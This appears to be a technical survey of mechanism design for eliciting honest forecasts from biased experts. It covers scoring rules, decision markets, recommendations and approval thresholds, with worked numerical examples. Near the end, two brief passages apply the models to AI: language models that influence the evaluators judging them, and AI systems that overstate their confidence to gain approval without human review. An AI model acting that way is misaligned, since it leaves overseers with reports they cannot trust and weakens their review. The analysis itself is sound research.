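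For λ = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the payment is 0.5r² − 0.4r. Adding 0.08 turns it into 0.5(r − 0.4)², which is never negative. The payment is then zero at the point of agreement, 0.4, and rises with distance from it, reaching 0.18 for a report of 1. In state 0.8 the expert would like the action 0.6. If she reports 0.6, she has no loss and receives 0.02. If she reports 0.8, she loses 0.04 but receives 0.08, so she is better off by 0.02 reporting honestly.

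A linear payment would not be enough for this expert. The receiver has to push her reports down in low states and up in high ones, and a constant slope pushes them in only one direction.

### Single crossing and monotonicity

Any payment based on the report alone needs some condition on λ. Consider a plant manager who knows how hazardous her plant is. An inspector wants the amount of inspection to equal the hazard θ, but she wants 0.75 − 0.5θ, so she wants less inspection the worse the plant is. An honest report brings no inspection in state 0 and a full unit in state 1. Either way the amount is 0.75 from her ideal, and the opposite report would bring it to 0.25 from her ideal. Lying would therefore reduce her loss by 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.5 in both states. To keep her honest, the inspector must pay at least 0.5 more for a report of 0 than for a report of 1 when the state is 0, and at least 0.5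 more for a report of 1 when the state is 1. A payment based on her report alone cannot meet both requirements.

The same comparison works for any two states. If the expert is honest in both, her gains from swapping the two reports cannot add up to more than zero. The payments cancel in this sum because each is added once and subtracted once, so her total gain from swapping the actions must not be positive. Under quadratic losses, this means her ideal must be at least as high in the state with the higher action as in the other state.

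With one-dimensional actions, this requirement is sufficient as well as necessary. For actions x < y and an ideal z, her gain from y rather than x is

(x − z)² − (y − z)² = (y − x)(2z − x − y),

which rises with z. If her ideal rises with the state, she is always willing to pay more for a higher action in a higher state. Economists call this property single crossing. Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, explains that a decision rule is then implementable exactly when it is monotone, meaning that the action never falls as the state rises. The receiver could, for example, implement θ + b/2, a compromise between the two ideals, if he could bind himself to take it.

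The implementable rules for the plant manager are those in which inspection never rises with the hazard. An inspector who acts on what he has learned wants to inspect more when the hazard is greater. If payments depend only on the manager's reports, the only credible outcome is the same amount of inspection in every state, and the inspector learns nothing useful.

Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, derive the monotonicity result from the same geometry as proper scoring rules. Under the payment (1 − λ)r² − 2br, and ignoring terms that the expert cannot influence, a report r earns her

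2λrm − λr².

For a fixed report r, this is a straight line in her belief m, tangent to the curve λm² at m = r. If λ is positive, the curve is convex and lies above its tangents, so honesty is optimal, as under a proper scoring rule. If λ is negative, the curve is concave and lies below its tangents, so she does better with any false report than with the truth. Frongillo and Kash also prove that, when the possible beliefs form a convex set, a score that deters sufficiently small lies also deters large ones.

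### Several dimensions and cyclic monotonicity

When the state has several dimensions, comparing pairs of states may not be enough. Suppose a receiver sets budgets for two products, measured as deviations from their averages, and wants them to equal the state. The expert knows which of four possible states holds, and her loss is the squared distance between the budgets and her own ideal.

| State | Expert's ideal budgets | Most tempting report |
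|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0.5) | (−1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| (0, −1) | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0) |

In each state, an honest report gives her a loss of 1.25 and the tempting report a loss of 0.25, so she gains 1 by lying. Payments could make her honest across any two states considered alone. For example, she gains 1 by reporting (0, 1) in state (1, 0), but would lose 3 by reporting (1, 0) in state (0, 1). The receiver could therefore make her honest in both states by paying 2 more for the report (1, 0).

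No payments can satisfy the conditions for all four states together. The report (1, 0) must earn at least 1 more than (0, 1), which must earn at least 1 more than (−1, 0), which must earn at least 1 more than (0, −1), which must earn at least 1 more than (1, 0). If the expert replaces each report with the next one in the cycle, she gains 4 in total, and the payments cancel out of that sum.

Rochet proved in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987) that payments can implement a decision rule exactly when the expert's total gain around every cycle of states is zero or negative. This condition is called cyclic monotonicity. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) describes it in terms of matching, where it means that reassigning the actions among the states in a cycle cannot increase the total value.

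Adding up the incentives, as in the example, shows that the condition is necessary. To show that it is sufficient, Rochet constructs the payments. He fixes a starting state and considers every chain of states leading from it to another state. Each link sets a minimum for how much better off the expert must be in one state than in the one before it, and these add up to a minimum for the whole chain. The largest minimum across all chains to a state becomes her net payoff in that state. If some cycle had a positive total, repeating it would raise the minimum without limit. Otherwise the largest minimum is finite, and the receiver can calculate payments that give the expert this net payoff.

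If the states fill a whole region and the expert's ideal is an affine function of the state, the condition becomes easy to check. Let her ideal for each budget respond to its own state at rates λ₁ and λ₂. Her ideal for the first budget must respond to the second state at the same rate p as her ideal for the second budget responds to the first state. In the table those two rates are −1 and 1. When they are equal, the payment

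(1 − λ₁)r₁² + (1 − λ₂)r₂² − 2pr₁r₂ − 2b₁r₁ − 2b₂r₂

makes honesty strictly optimal if λ₁ is positive and λ₁λ₂ exceeds p². Here b₁ and b₂ are the constant parts of her ideals. Frongillo and Kash describe the equal-rates requirement as path independence. The receiver can build a payment by adding up the corrections for small lies along a route from one report to another, but only if every route gives the same total.

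*Convex Choice* (2024) cites a theorem by Saks and Yu that, for payoffs of this kind, pairwise monotonicity guarantees implementability if the expert's possible types form a convex set. Rochet states that the number of outcomes must also be finite. The theorem does not apply to the example because its four isolated states do not form a convex set. If the states in between were added and the receiver still wanted to match each one exactly, the theorem still would not apply, because the number of actions would be infinite.

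### What a verifiable state adds

If the receiver will learn the state, he can add an accuracy penalty k(r − θ)² to the payment for the report. The expert's expected net score then equals

−(λ + k)(r − m)²

plus terms that do not depend on r. Honesty is strictly optimal whenever λ + k is positive, so a large enough k works for any λ. For the plant manager, λ is −0.5, and any k above 0.5 is enough. The penalty alone would only reduce her lies, and the payment for the report would only make honesty her worst choice, but together they make her honest.

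One choice of k makes the payment linear in the report again. With k = 1 − λ, the terms in r² cancel. After dropping a term in θ² that the expert cannot influence, the receiver pays

2r[(1 − λ)θ − b].

The payment per unit of the report is twice the gap between the state and the expert's ideal action. The plant manager would receive 3θ − 1.5 per unit of reported hazard, so she would pay 1.5 per unit if the plant turned out perfectly safe and earn 1.5 per unit if the hazard were 1.

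This works even when her ideal x(θ) is not an affine function of the state θ. Adding 2r(θ − x(θ)) to her stake gives 2rθ − r², apart from terms she cannot influence, and that is a proper score for the mean. In several dimensions, the receiver uses a separate rate for each component of the report, which also solves the problem of the four budget states. A linear score is therefore enough for any known quadratic stake of this kind if the state is verifiable, but only for a constant bias if the state is never observed.

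When the expert's ideal decision is affine in θ, the receiver does not need to know the exact state. An unbiased estimate of θ gives the expert the same expected payment, provided that she can neither influence nor predict its error. *Detecting Profitable Deviations* (Rahman 2009) extends Rochet's theorem to receivers who observe information correlated with what the expert knows. Roughly, a decision rule is implementable if the expert cannot profit from any lie that leaves the receiver's observations unchanged. Reporting a hazard of 0 in a dangerous plant is profitable, but an inspector who later sees an accident record can detect the lie.

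### What the payments assume

These results rely on quasilinear utility, meaning that the expert's payoff is her stake plus the money she receives, and money is always worth the same to her. Otherwise the payments would not cancel when the receiver adds up the expert's incentives. *The converse envelope theorem* (2019) shows that the standard proof that increasing decision rules are implementable fails without quasilinearity, and gives a different one. The receiver must also know the exchange rate between money and the expert's loss. If a unit of money offsets two units of loss, the correct charge for a constant bias is b per unit of the report, not 2b.

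The decision maker also needs to know the expert's bias. If it could be either 0.1 or 0.2, no single charge works, because the first requires 0.2 per unit and the second requires 0.4. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (Cowgill, 2026) studies the same problem for yes-or-no decisions when only the expert knows her stake.

Finally, the receiver must be able to make payments as large as the formulas require. When nobody observes the state, exact reports in the running example require payments that fall by 0.2 per unit. If every payment had to lie between 0 and 0.1, the receiver could obtain exact reports over at most half the range of states. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) studies limited budgets, using the example of a city deciding how much to invest in flood defences. It proposes a mechanism that concentrates incentives where the decision is most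 sensitive to beliefs. This saves money if many reports lead to the same decision, but in the running example the action is equally sensitive to the report across the whole range.

### Promising to pay and promising to act

A receiver who promises a payment does not also have to promise an action. If the payment makes the expert honest, the receiver wants to set the action equal to her report, so the arrangement is credible as long as he keeps his promise to pay. But the payment must depend on the report, not on the action. If he owed the expert 0.2(1 − a) after choosing action a, he could pay her less by choosing a higher action. Knowing the state θ, he would minimise (a − θ)² + 0.2(1 − a) by setting a = θ + 0.1, which is the action the expert prefers.

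Krishna and Morgan prove that a receiver who can promise payments but not actions should never pay for exact reports in every state. Suppose he does so in the running example, and then stops asking for exact reports above 0.9. When the state is above 0.9, the expert now says only that it is in the top tenth, and he chooses 0.95. His average loss from worse decisions rises by less than 0.0001. But the payment she needs to report exactly in state 0.9 falls from 0.02 to 0.0075, and the payment for every lower state falls by the same 0.0125.

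For b = 0.1, their formulas give a best contract in which the expert reports exactly in states up to 0.2 and receives 0.05 − 0.2r. In higher states she says only whether the state is above or below 0.4, and she receives nothing. If the receiver can also promise actions, the best contract gives her the action 1.5θ + 0.05 in states up to 0.1, with a payment of at most 0.0075. In higher states she gets her ideal action, capped at 0.9, and no payment.

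The table compares the receiver's average costs when b = 0.1, nobody observes the state, and payments cannot be negative.

| Arrangement | Loss from the action | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.0833 | 0 | 0.0833 |
| Two unpaid messages | 0.0308 | 0 | 0.0308 |
| Payment for full honesty | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| Best contract, promising payments only | 0.0187 | 0.0060 | 0.0247 |
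| Expert chooses freely, unpaid | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Best contract, promising payments and actions | 0.0083 | 0.0003 | 0.0085 |

At this bias, the receiver gains far more from committing to actions than from committing to payments. He loses less than half as much by letting the expert choose freely as he does under the best contract that leaves the action to him. Krishna and Morgan find that this ranking reverses only when the bias exceeds about 0.244. Payments also add little once he can restrict her choice. If he let her take any action up to 0.9 without pay, his loss would be 0.0087, and the best contract that combines payments with restrictions lowers it by only about 0.0002.

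## When only the chosen action's outcome is seen

An investor who funds one of two projects never learns how the other would have turned out, so nobody can check a forecast for it. An expert who earns more for accurate forecasts can exploit this even if she has no stake in either project.

Suppose the expert knows that project A would succeed with probability 0.6 and project B with probability 0.1. The receiver asks her for a forecast of each, funds the project with the higher forecast, and charges her the Brier penalty on that forecast.

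An honest forecast of p carries an expected penalty of p(1 − p), so if she is honest and he funds A, her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she instead reports the true 0.1 for B but 0.05 for A, he funds B. Her expected penalty drops to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and his chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Nobody can test her false forecast for A, because he didn't fund it.

She understates A because that lie carries no penalty. If she exaggerated B's prospects instead, she would have to report more than 0.6 to get it funded, and the receiver would then score her on that forecast. Her expected penalty would be at least 0.09 + 0.5² = 0.34.

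### Predictable projects and good projects

The expected penalty for an honest forecast is largest at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero as success or failure becomes certain. The rule therefore makes the expert prefer predictable projects, while the receiver wants successful ones. Their preferences agree when both projects are more likely than not to succeed, but here the expert prefers B because it is almost sure to fail.

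The Brier rule is symmetric, meaning that swapping the labels "success" and "failure" would not change the penalties. Every symmetric, strictly proper rule has the same flaw. The expected payment for an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of p with the same value at p and 1 − p, so it is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises as p moves away from 0.5. B's probability is 0.4 away from 0.5 and A's is only 0.1 away, so the expert expects to earn more if the receiver funds B. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric rule gives the expert the right incentives when the receiver always takes the action with the best forecast. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that symmetry is attractive because the receiver does not have to specify his preferences over every outcome.

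If the receiver adds a bonus of 1 for success to the Brier payment, an expert who forecasts q gets 2q − q² after a success and −q² after a failure. An honest forecast of p then earns her p² on average. That is 0.36 for A and 0.01 for B, so she now wants the receiver to fund A. She also wants to report A's probability correctly. Her forecast for B still does not affect her payment as long as it is below 0.6.

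Decision markets run into the same difficulty. Hanson proposed them in 1999 as a way to pool forecasts from many people. Traders predict the outcome of each action, the receiver takes the action with the best final forecast, and the organiser cancels the trades on all the others. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give the example of a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. The current market forecast is a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is 1/3. Traders earn the amount by which they improve on the previous forecast's score. If she reports honestly, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she left the wind forecast unchanged. If she reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the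 company invests in solar, and under the paper's quadratic rule she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues show that the receiver can obtain honest forecasts for all the actions if he chooses at random, gives every action some chance, and divides the payment by the probability of the action he took. Let π_A and π_B be the probabilities with which he funds each project after seeing the forecasts. Let L_A and L_B be the expected Brier penalties that her two forecasts would incur if he tested them. Her overall expected penalty is

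π_A × (L_A/π_A) + π_B × (L_B/π_B) = L_A + L_B.

Because the probabilities cancel, her expected penalty is the same as if he funded both projects and scored both forecasts, so she cannot gain by changing his choice.

Suppose he funds the project with the higher forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If the expert reports honestly, her expected penalty is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. If she reports slightly less than 0.1 for A, it rises by slightly more than 0.5², to about 0.58. The division is essential because without it, the same lie would lower her expected penalty from 0.225 to 0.13.

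Chen and colleagues compare the receiver to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant rarely marks, unless those questions carry proportionately more weight when he does mark them.

A decision market needs randomisation. If the receiver never takes some action, two traders who disagree only about that action have the same expected payment from every report. The same report is then best for both, and it cannot match both traders' beliefs. A single expert's forecast can sometimes rule out an action, but only in exceptional cases, where an arbitrarily small change in her forecast would give every action some chance of being taken.

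Randomising costs the receiver something in bad decisions, and he can reduce that cost only by threatening larger penalties.

| Chance of funding the project with the lower forecast | Overall chance of success | Largest possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.595 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.5995 | 1,000 |

The decision maker could shrink all the penalties so that none exceeded 1. But if he funds the weaker project only one time in a hundred, the expert would lose only 0.0025 from a lie that used to lose her 0.25, and even a tiny stake in the decision would outweigh that loss. If he leaves the penalties large, a risk-averse expert may distort her forecasts to avoid them.

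The receiver must also commit to the lottery. Once he believes that A is better, he would rather fund it for certain, but he must still follow the lottery even if the alternative is disastrous. The expert need not know the probabilities in advance, but she must believe that every action might be chosen and that he will apply the correct weights. Hudson points out that people often cannot commit to sufficiently bad actions and may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices.

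Traders may find weighted scores awkward to use. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, design a version in which traders buy and sell securities instead. Expected payoffs are the same as under the scoring rule, although the spread of actual payoffs may differ.

### Asking for a recommendation

A receiver who only wants to take the best action does not need a forecast for every action. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what he can learn if the expert recommends one action and predicts its outcome. In the simplest version of their model, the receiver always follows the recommendation and pays the expert according to her prediction and the outcome. He wants to maximize his expected utility over outcomes. The expert is risk-neutral and cares only about the payment, which must make honesty optimal for her whatever she believes about the actions.

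These premises greatly limit rewards for accuracy. Suppose the possible outcomes are worth 0, 50 and 100 to the receiver. One action is certain to yield 50, while another yields 0 or 100 with equal probability. If an honest expert earned more by recommending the certain action, she would still earn more by recommending it after the gamble improved slightly, even though the receiver would then prefer the gamble. The reverse problem would arise if she earned more by recommending the gamble and the certain action improved slightly. Her expected payment for honesty must therefore be the same for both actions, and for any others with the same expected utility.

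The receiver therefore cannot give the expert a strict incentive to reveal anything about the recommended action except its expected utility. Take any prediction that has a mean of 50 and gives all three outcomes some probability. The expert's expected payment for reporting it is a linear function of the true probabilities. Honesty earns her the same expected payment for every action worth 50. Reporting this prediction for such an action never earns more than that, and earns exactly that when the prediction is true. A linear function that reaches its maximum in the interior of a region is constant there, so the expert loses nothing by reporting this prediction for any action worth 50, even if it misstates the risk.

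The same step determines how the payment depends on the outcome. The prediction must earn the expert the same average payment whether the outcome is certain to be 50 or equally likely to be 0 or 100, so the payment after 50 must lie exactly halfway between the payments after 0 and 100. Applied to other outcomes, this argument makes the payment affine in the realised utility, apart from edge cases such as predictions that rule an outcome out. The slope cannot be negative, because the expert would then recommend the worst action.

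Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret the slope as a number of shares in the receiver's project. Giving the expert a fixed share is enough to obtain the best recommendation, but the receiver doesn't learn the recommended action's expected utility. To learn that too, the receiver can sell the expert shares at a rising price. Each share pays 1 if the project succeeds, and the price per share of the next small fraction equals the number of shares she already holds. An expert who recommends A buys 0.6 shares, because the price then reaches the expected value of a share. She pays 0.18 for shares worth 0.36 on average, so her expected profit is 0.18. With B she would buy 0.1 shares and expect a profit of 0.005. This contract pays exactly half as much as the Brier rule with a success bonus, which pays 2q − q² on success and −q² on failure.

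The payment must therefore be affine in the realised utility, but the number of shares must vary with the report if the receiver wants to learn the action's value. If his loss is quadratic, the realised utility is −(a − θ)², so the payment is affine in his loss and quadratic in the state. This restriction applies when the action affects the outcome that the expert predicts. In the running example, the receiver learns θ whatever he does, so he can still use payments that are affine in the state.

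The result also depends on the receiver caring only about expected utility. Chen and colleagues study recommendations for a wider class of preferences and find that an expert can have a strict incentive to reveal the whole outcome distribution if the receiver's preferences over probabilities are strictly convex. In the extreme case where the receiver simply wants the most predictable project, the Brier rule would be ideal.

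Oesterheld and Conitzer's analysis implies that when there are several experts, none of them may profit from the project's failure. The receiver must therefore forbid short-selling, at least when each expert's information could still overturn the others' advice. He also cannot pay experts by how far they change his mind, as a prediction market does. Two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected utility must earn the same expected payment, even if one changes the decision and the other only confirms it.

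### An expert with a stake of her own

Now suppose the expert gains 0.5 if the receiver funds B. Under the Brier rule with the success bonus, she expects 0.36 if he funds A. If he funds B, she expects 0.51, made up of 0.01 from the payment and her private gain of 0.5, so she steers him towards B. A receiver who knows about the gain can deduct 0.5 whenever he funds B, as in Boutilier's compensation rule. He can still deduct her gain if it depends on whether B succeeds, because he sees the outcome of the project he funds and does not need to know what would have happened to A.

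Under the lottery, he must subtract the stake without dividing it by the probability of the action. She receives her private gain only if he funds B, and he makes the deduction only then, so subtracting the full stake offsets her gain. With no deduction, understating A would raise B's chance from 0.1 to 0.9 and increase her expected private gain by 0.4, more than the 0.25 she would lose in accuracy.

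If the receiver does not know the expert's stake but can bound it, he can limit his loss by giving her a fixed share of his utility. Suppose he pays her c for each unit, and let D be the most she could gain privately from one action rather than another. She recommends an inferior action only if her private gain is at least c times his loss, so his expected loss is at most D/c. To stop her from recommending B when D is 0.5, he must pay her more than 1 for each success. That may be cheap if he values success highly.

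Under quadratic losses, the charge of 2b per unit offsets a constant bias. It does not depend on any outcome, so it works whichever outcomes the receiver will observe. It would not help with a disinterested forecaster, or with one who wants B funded, because neither loses anything herself when her report is inaccurate.

### Proxy outcomes and audits

The receiver may be able to score the forecast for a rejected project against a proxy, something he observes whichever project he chooses. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) uses proxies so that the decision need not be random. The idea comes from peer prediction, which uses one person's report to help verify another's. For example, a diner's review can serve as evidence of a restaurant's quality.

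Suppose an independent laboratory tests both projects before the receiver chooses. A project that would succeed passes with probability 0.8, and one that would fail passes with probability 0.3. A forecast of q then implies a probability of 0.3 + 0.5q that the project passes, and the receiver can score that probability with the Brier rule for both projects. The expert no longer gains by steering the receiver's choice. But the expected penalty for a misreport is only a quarter of its squared size, because changing the forecast changes the implied pass probability by only half as much, and the penalty would be zero if the test were pure noise.

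The receiver must also know how the proxy relates to success. If good projects pass with probability 0.7 but he assumes 0.8, an expert who believes 0.6 does best to report 0.48. The expert must also be unable to influence the proxy. Della Penna (2026, *Beyond Self-Resolution*) studies this danger in systems where language models may both read advice and judge it. Della Penna finds that the expert will still advise honestly if lying would lose her more than D + 2Lε under an evaluation she cannot influence. D is her private interest in the decision, L is how much her payment can vary with the evaluation, and ε bounds how far the actual evaluation departs from the independent one. Larger payments can outweigh D, but they raise L in proportion, so they cannot compensate for a compromised evaluator.

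*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) considers a user who can audit the forecast itself, for instance by obtaining the expert's documents, and fine her for misreporting. It proposes paying her a fixed salary and relying on the fine to keep her honest. If the receiver did this for both projects, the expert would gain nothing by steering him towards B, and any fine that grew with the size of the lie would make honesty strictly better. Keeping the Brier penalty alongside the fine can make lying profitable. If A's chance of success were 0.3 and the expected fine equalled the squared misreport, understating A would lower the expert's expected Brier penalty by 0.12 and add only 0.04 in expected fines.

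The fixed salary works only if honest forecasts carry the lowest risk of a fine. If the auditor finds a false forecast of 0.05 as plausible as an honest forecast of 0.6, the expert has no reason to report honestly. Chan acknowledges that the model assumes some knowledge of the true probability, which is what the receiver wanted from the expert.

### Competing forecasters

Hudson uses a second forecaster in place of a test or an audit. Each forecaster's reward is her accuracy score on the chosen action minus her rival's, so the two rewards always add up to zero. The receiver takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each project and funds the project with the best resulting forecast.

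If both are honest, he funds A and both score zero. Suppose instead that both understate A, so he funds B. Either can then report 0.6 for A, which is enough to get it funded, and beat her rival by the square of the rival's error. If one overstates B and gets it funded, the other can win in the same way by reporting 0.1 for B. Neither forecaster benefits from an easier project, because it is equally easy for her rival. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the receiver takes his preferred action and both forecasts for it are correct. Forecasts for the other actions may still be false. Conversely, any symmetric scoring rule that achieves this result must be zero-sum.

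The theorem assumes that the forecasters have the same information. Suppose an honest rival believes that A will succeed with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.55, while the better-informed expert agrees about A but knows that B's probability is 0.1. The receiver averages their forecasts, a rule that also works when they share the same beliefs. If both report honestly, he funds A and both score zero. If she reports zero for A, the averages become 0.3 for A and 0.325 for B. He then funds B, the project her rival is most wrong about, and she beats her rival by 0.45², or about 0.20. Hudson also trained small neural networks as competing forecasters in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Competition still removed most of the manipulation there, including between networks whose predictions differed slightly.

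Competition does not stop private stakes from distorting reports either. A forecaster who gains 0.5 if the receiver funds B can report slightly more than 0.6 for it. She loses about 0.25 to her honest rival, which leaves her a net gain of about 0.25.

A forecaster may care mainly about being judged better than a rival. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) models a government that makes repeated decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives. The public sees only the results of the government's decisions. Each side wants the public to select it, and one side knows everything the other knows and more. If they choose simultaneously, the public can identify the better-informed side in the long run by averaging a suitable score. If one side responds to the other's choice, no such score works in general. Even with simultaneous choices between two options,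 no score can both identify the better-informed side and secure more than half of the best achievable welfare, and choosing at random already secures half.

Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, apply competition to an earlier step, the choice of which outcomes to forecast. In their example, a receiver compares an old software system with a new one that has a higher risk of major failure. He chooses the old system if the forecasts separate major failures from minor ones, and the new system if they lump the two together. A single expert cannot have a strict incentive to supply the simplest list that contains everything relevant. The simplest possible list would have to earn the highest score, or she would not submit it when it was sufficient. But then she could submit it every time, even when it left out something relevant. Hudson and colleagues therefore let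 a second expert divide the outcomes more finely, and reward the second expert at the first's expense if the finer division changes the decision. Their mechanism also assumes that both experts have the same beliefs.

### Forecasts that change the probability

In the two-project example, the expert's forecast determines which project the receiver tests, but it doesn't change the chance of success, which is 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B. In other cases, a forecast can change the probability of the event it describes. Researchers call this performative prediction. For example, if a newspaper predicts a bank run, its readers may withdraw their money and make the run more likely.

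Chan models this by letting the true probability move towards the forecast. Suppose an event has probability 0.6 without a forecast, and a forecast of r changes it to 0.2r + 0.48. A forecast of 0.6 leaves the probability unchanged, so it would be accurate. But the Brier rule gives higher expected scores for more predictable events, so the expert maximises her expected score by reporting about 0.633, which raises the probability to about 0.607. An audit with an expected fine equal to the squared misreport lowers her forecast to about 0.613. Chan proves that, in this model, no finite fine makes her exactly honest under a strictly proper rule unless the original probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. The fixed salary with an audit does make her honest.

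Honesty is harder to define when several forecasts would be accurate. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it equals the probability that results from announcing it. In their model of a bank run, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points. Under the Brier rule, however, the expert does best by announcing that a run is certain, which is not a fixed point. This announcement raises the probability of a run to about 0.95 and gives her an expected penalty of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 0.1.

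The size of the error follows from the convex function G behind the scoring rule. If f(r) is the probability that results from forecast r, the expert's expected score is G(r) + G′(r)(f(r) − r). At her best forecast between 0 and 1 this has a slope of zero, so

r − f(r) = f′(r)G′(r)/G″(r).

The error grows with her influence on the event, f′, and with the slope of G, and it shrinks as G becomes more curved. For yes-or-no events, the receiver can make the error as small as he likes. With G(r) = e^(kr), for instance, it is f′(r)/k. But for a given maximum payment, a large k leaves almost no incentive for accuracy at low forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error when there are more than two outcomes. In their simulations with the quadratic rule, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

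If the forecast affects the event only through the receiver's decision, he can ask for a separate forecast for each action he might take. As Hudson notes, the expert then can't influence any of the probabilities, but she can again choose which forecast he will test.

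## When the score is fixed and only the approval rule can change

A department head who wants honest forecasts from his engineers may have no say in how they are paid, because the company gives everyone the same accuracy bonus. He decides only which projects to approve. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma show that he can still make the right decision about every project, as long as approval is not worth too much to the engineers. But any rule that does this leads some of them to misreport.

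Suppose an engineer wants to run a project without supervision. She knows the probability p that it will succeed, and she reports r. The head approves with probability q(r). If he refuses, the project goes ahead under supervision, so the company can score her report against the result either way. She chooses r to maximise

γq(r) − βD(p, r).

Here γ is the value of approval to her, β is the weight of the accuracy bonus, and D(p, r) is the Bregman divergence, the expected reward she gives up by misreporting. This is Boutilier's net score with a payment that the receiver cannot change. Only the ratio γ/β affects her choice. If it is 0.04 and the company uses the Brier rule, she maximises

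0.04q(r) − (r − p)²,

so she will misreport by up to 0.2 to turn a certain refusal into a certain approval.

To the head, an unsupervised success is worth 2 more than supervision, and an unsupervised failure is worth 3 less. Approval is therefore worth 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 to him on average, which is positive when p is above 0.6. He would like to approve every project above 0.6 and none below, which would gain him 0.4 per project on average if all beliefs are equally likely. In general, if success, failure and refusal are worth u_s, u_f and u_d to the receiver, his break-even probability is (u_d − u_f)/(u_s − u_f).

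The paper applies the model to AI systems that report their confidence in a proposed action and are rewarded in training both for accuracy and for being allowed to act without human review.

### Why approval cannot rise in a straight line

Suppose the head approves with a probability equal to the report, so that q(r) = r. The engineer then does best to report p + 0.02, unless that would exceed 1. This affine rule has the same effect as the constant bias in the running example, and anyone who knows the rule can subtract 0.02 from her report. But the head sorts projects badly, approving 52 per cent of the time when her belief is 0.5 and refusing 28 per cent of the time when it is 0.7.

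No affine rule can refuse every project below 0.6 and still approve any above it, whichever proper score the company uses. The head must refuse every report below 0.6, because otherwise an engineer who honestly reports such a belief could sometimes win approval. But an affine rule that equals zero over a range of reports equals zero everywhere, so it approves no project.

An approval rule that responds to reports also cannot keep everyone honest. An engineer who believes p will be honest only if reporting r would raise her chance of approval by no more than (r − p)²/0.04. If we divide the distance from 0.5 to 0.7 into 1,000 steps of 0.0002, the chance of approval can rise by at most one in a million over each step, and so by at most 0.001 in total. Using more steps brings this limit as close to zero as we like, so if everyone is honest, a report of 0.7 cannot lead to approval more often than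 a report of 0.5.

### Setting the bar above the break-even point

If the head approved every report of 0.6 or more, engineers with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.6 would report 0.6. He would approve their projects too, and lose a quarter of the gain from perfect sorting. He can prevent this by raising the bar until an engineer at the break-even point would give up exactly as much accuracy pay as approval is worth to her. Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the reserve report, r₀. It satisfies

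D(0.6, r₀) = γ/β.

Under the Brier rule this becomes (r₀ − 0.6)² = 0.04, so the bar is 0.8.

| True belief | Accuracy cost of reaching the bar | Report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.5 | Refuse |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.6 or 0.8 | Either |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.8 | Approve |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Approve |

An engineer whose belief is 0.5 would have to give up 0.09 to get an approval worth 0.04 to her, so she tells the truth. An engineer whose belief is 0.7 gives up only 0.01, so she reports 0.8 and gets the approval, which the head also wants. At 0.6 both the engineer and the head are indifferent. Every decision is right, even though every engineer with a belief between 0.6 and 0.8 reports 0.8.

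These engineers would also have to exaggerate under any other rule that sorted projects perfectly. If a report r above 0.6 led to approval with a probability greater than (r − 0.6)²/0.04, engineers just below the break-even point would send it. The probability of approval therefore has to stay below 1 until r reaches 0.8. The head wants to approve all projects between 0.6 and 0.8 for certain, so the engineers who propose them must report at least 0.8.

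The head does not need to know how common good projects are, because the bar depends only on the score, the break-even probability and the value of approval. In Myerson's theory of auctions, by contrast, a seller's best reserve price depends on the distribution of bidders' valuations.

But he does need to know which score the company uses. Under the logarithmic rule, with the same ratio of 0.04, the bar is about 0.731. If he kept it at 0.8, engineers with beliefs between 0.6 and about 0.68 would expect to lose more by exaggerating than they would gain from approval, and he would wrongly refuse their projects.

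### When approval is worth too much

The bar can't be above 1, so the method works only if γ/β is at most D(0.6, 1). Under the Brier rule this limit is 0.4², or 0.16, and the example's ratio of 0.04 is well within it. If the ratio were 0.25, everyone with a belief above 0.5 would be willing to report 1. The logarithmic rule has no such limit, because someone who reports 1 and is wrong receives an infinite penalty.

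When the ratio is 0.25, the head can still separate the projects at exactly 0.6 by approving reports of 1 only 64 per cent of the time. The chance of approval is worth 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16, which just offsets the score an engineer at the break-even point expects to lose by reporting 1. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this is the best rule that approves no project below break-even. But it turns away 36 per cent of the good projects. If all beliefs are equally likely, it earns the head 0.256 on average. He would earn 0.375 by approving every report of 1 and accepting some bad projects with beliefs between 0.5 and 0.6.

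### How steep the rule must be

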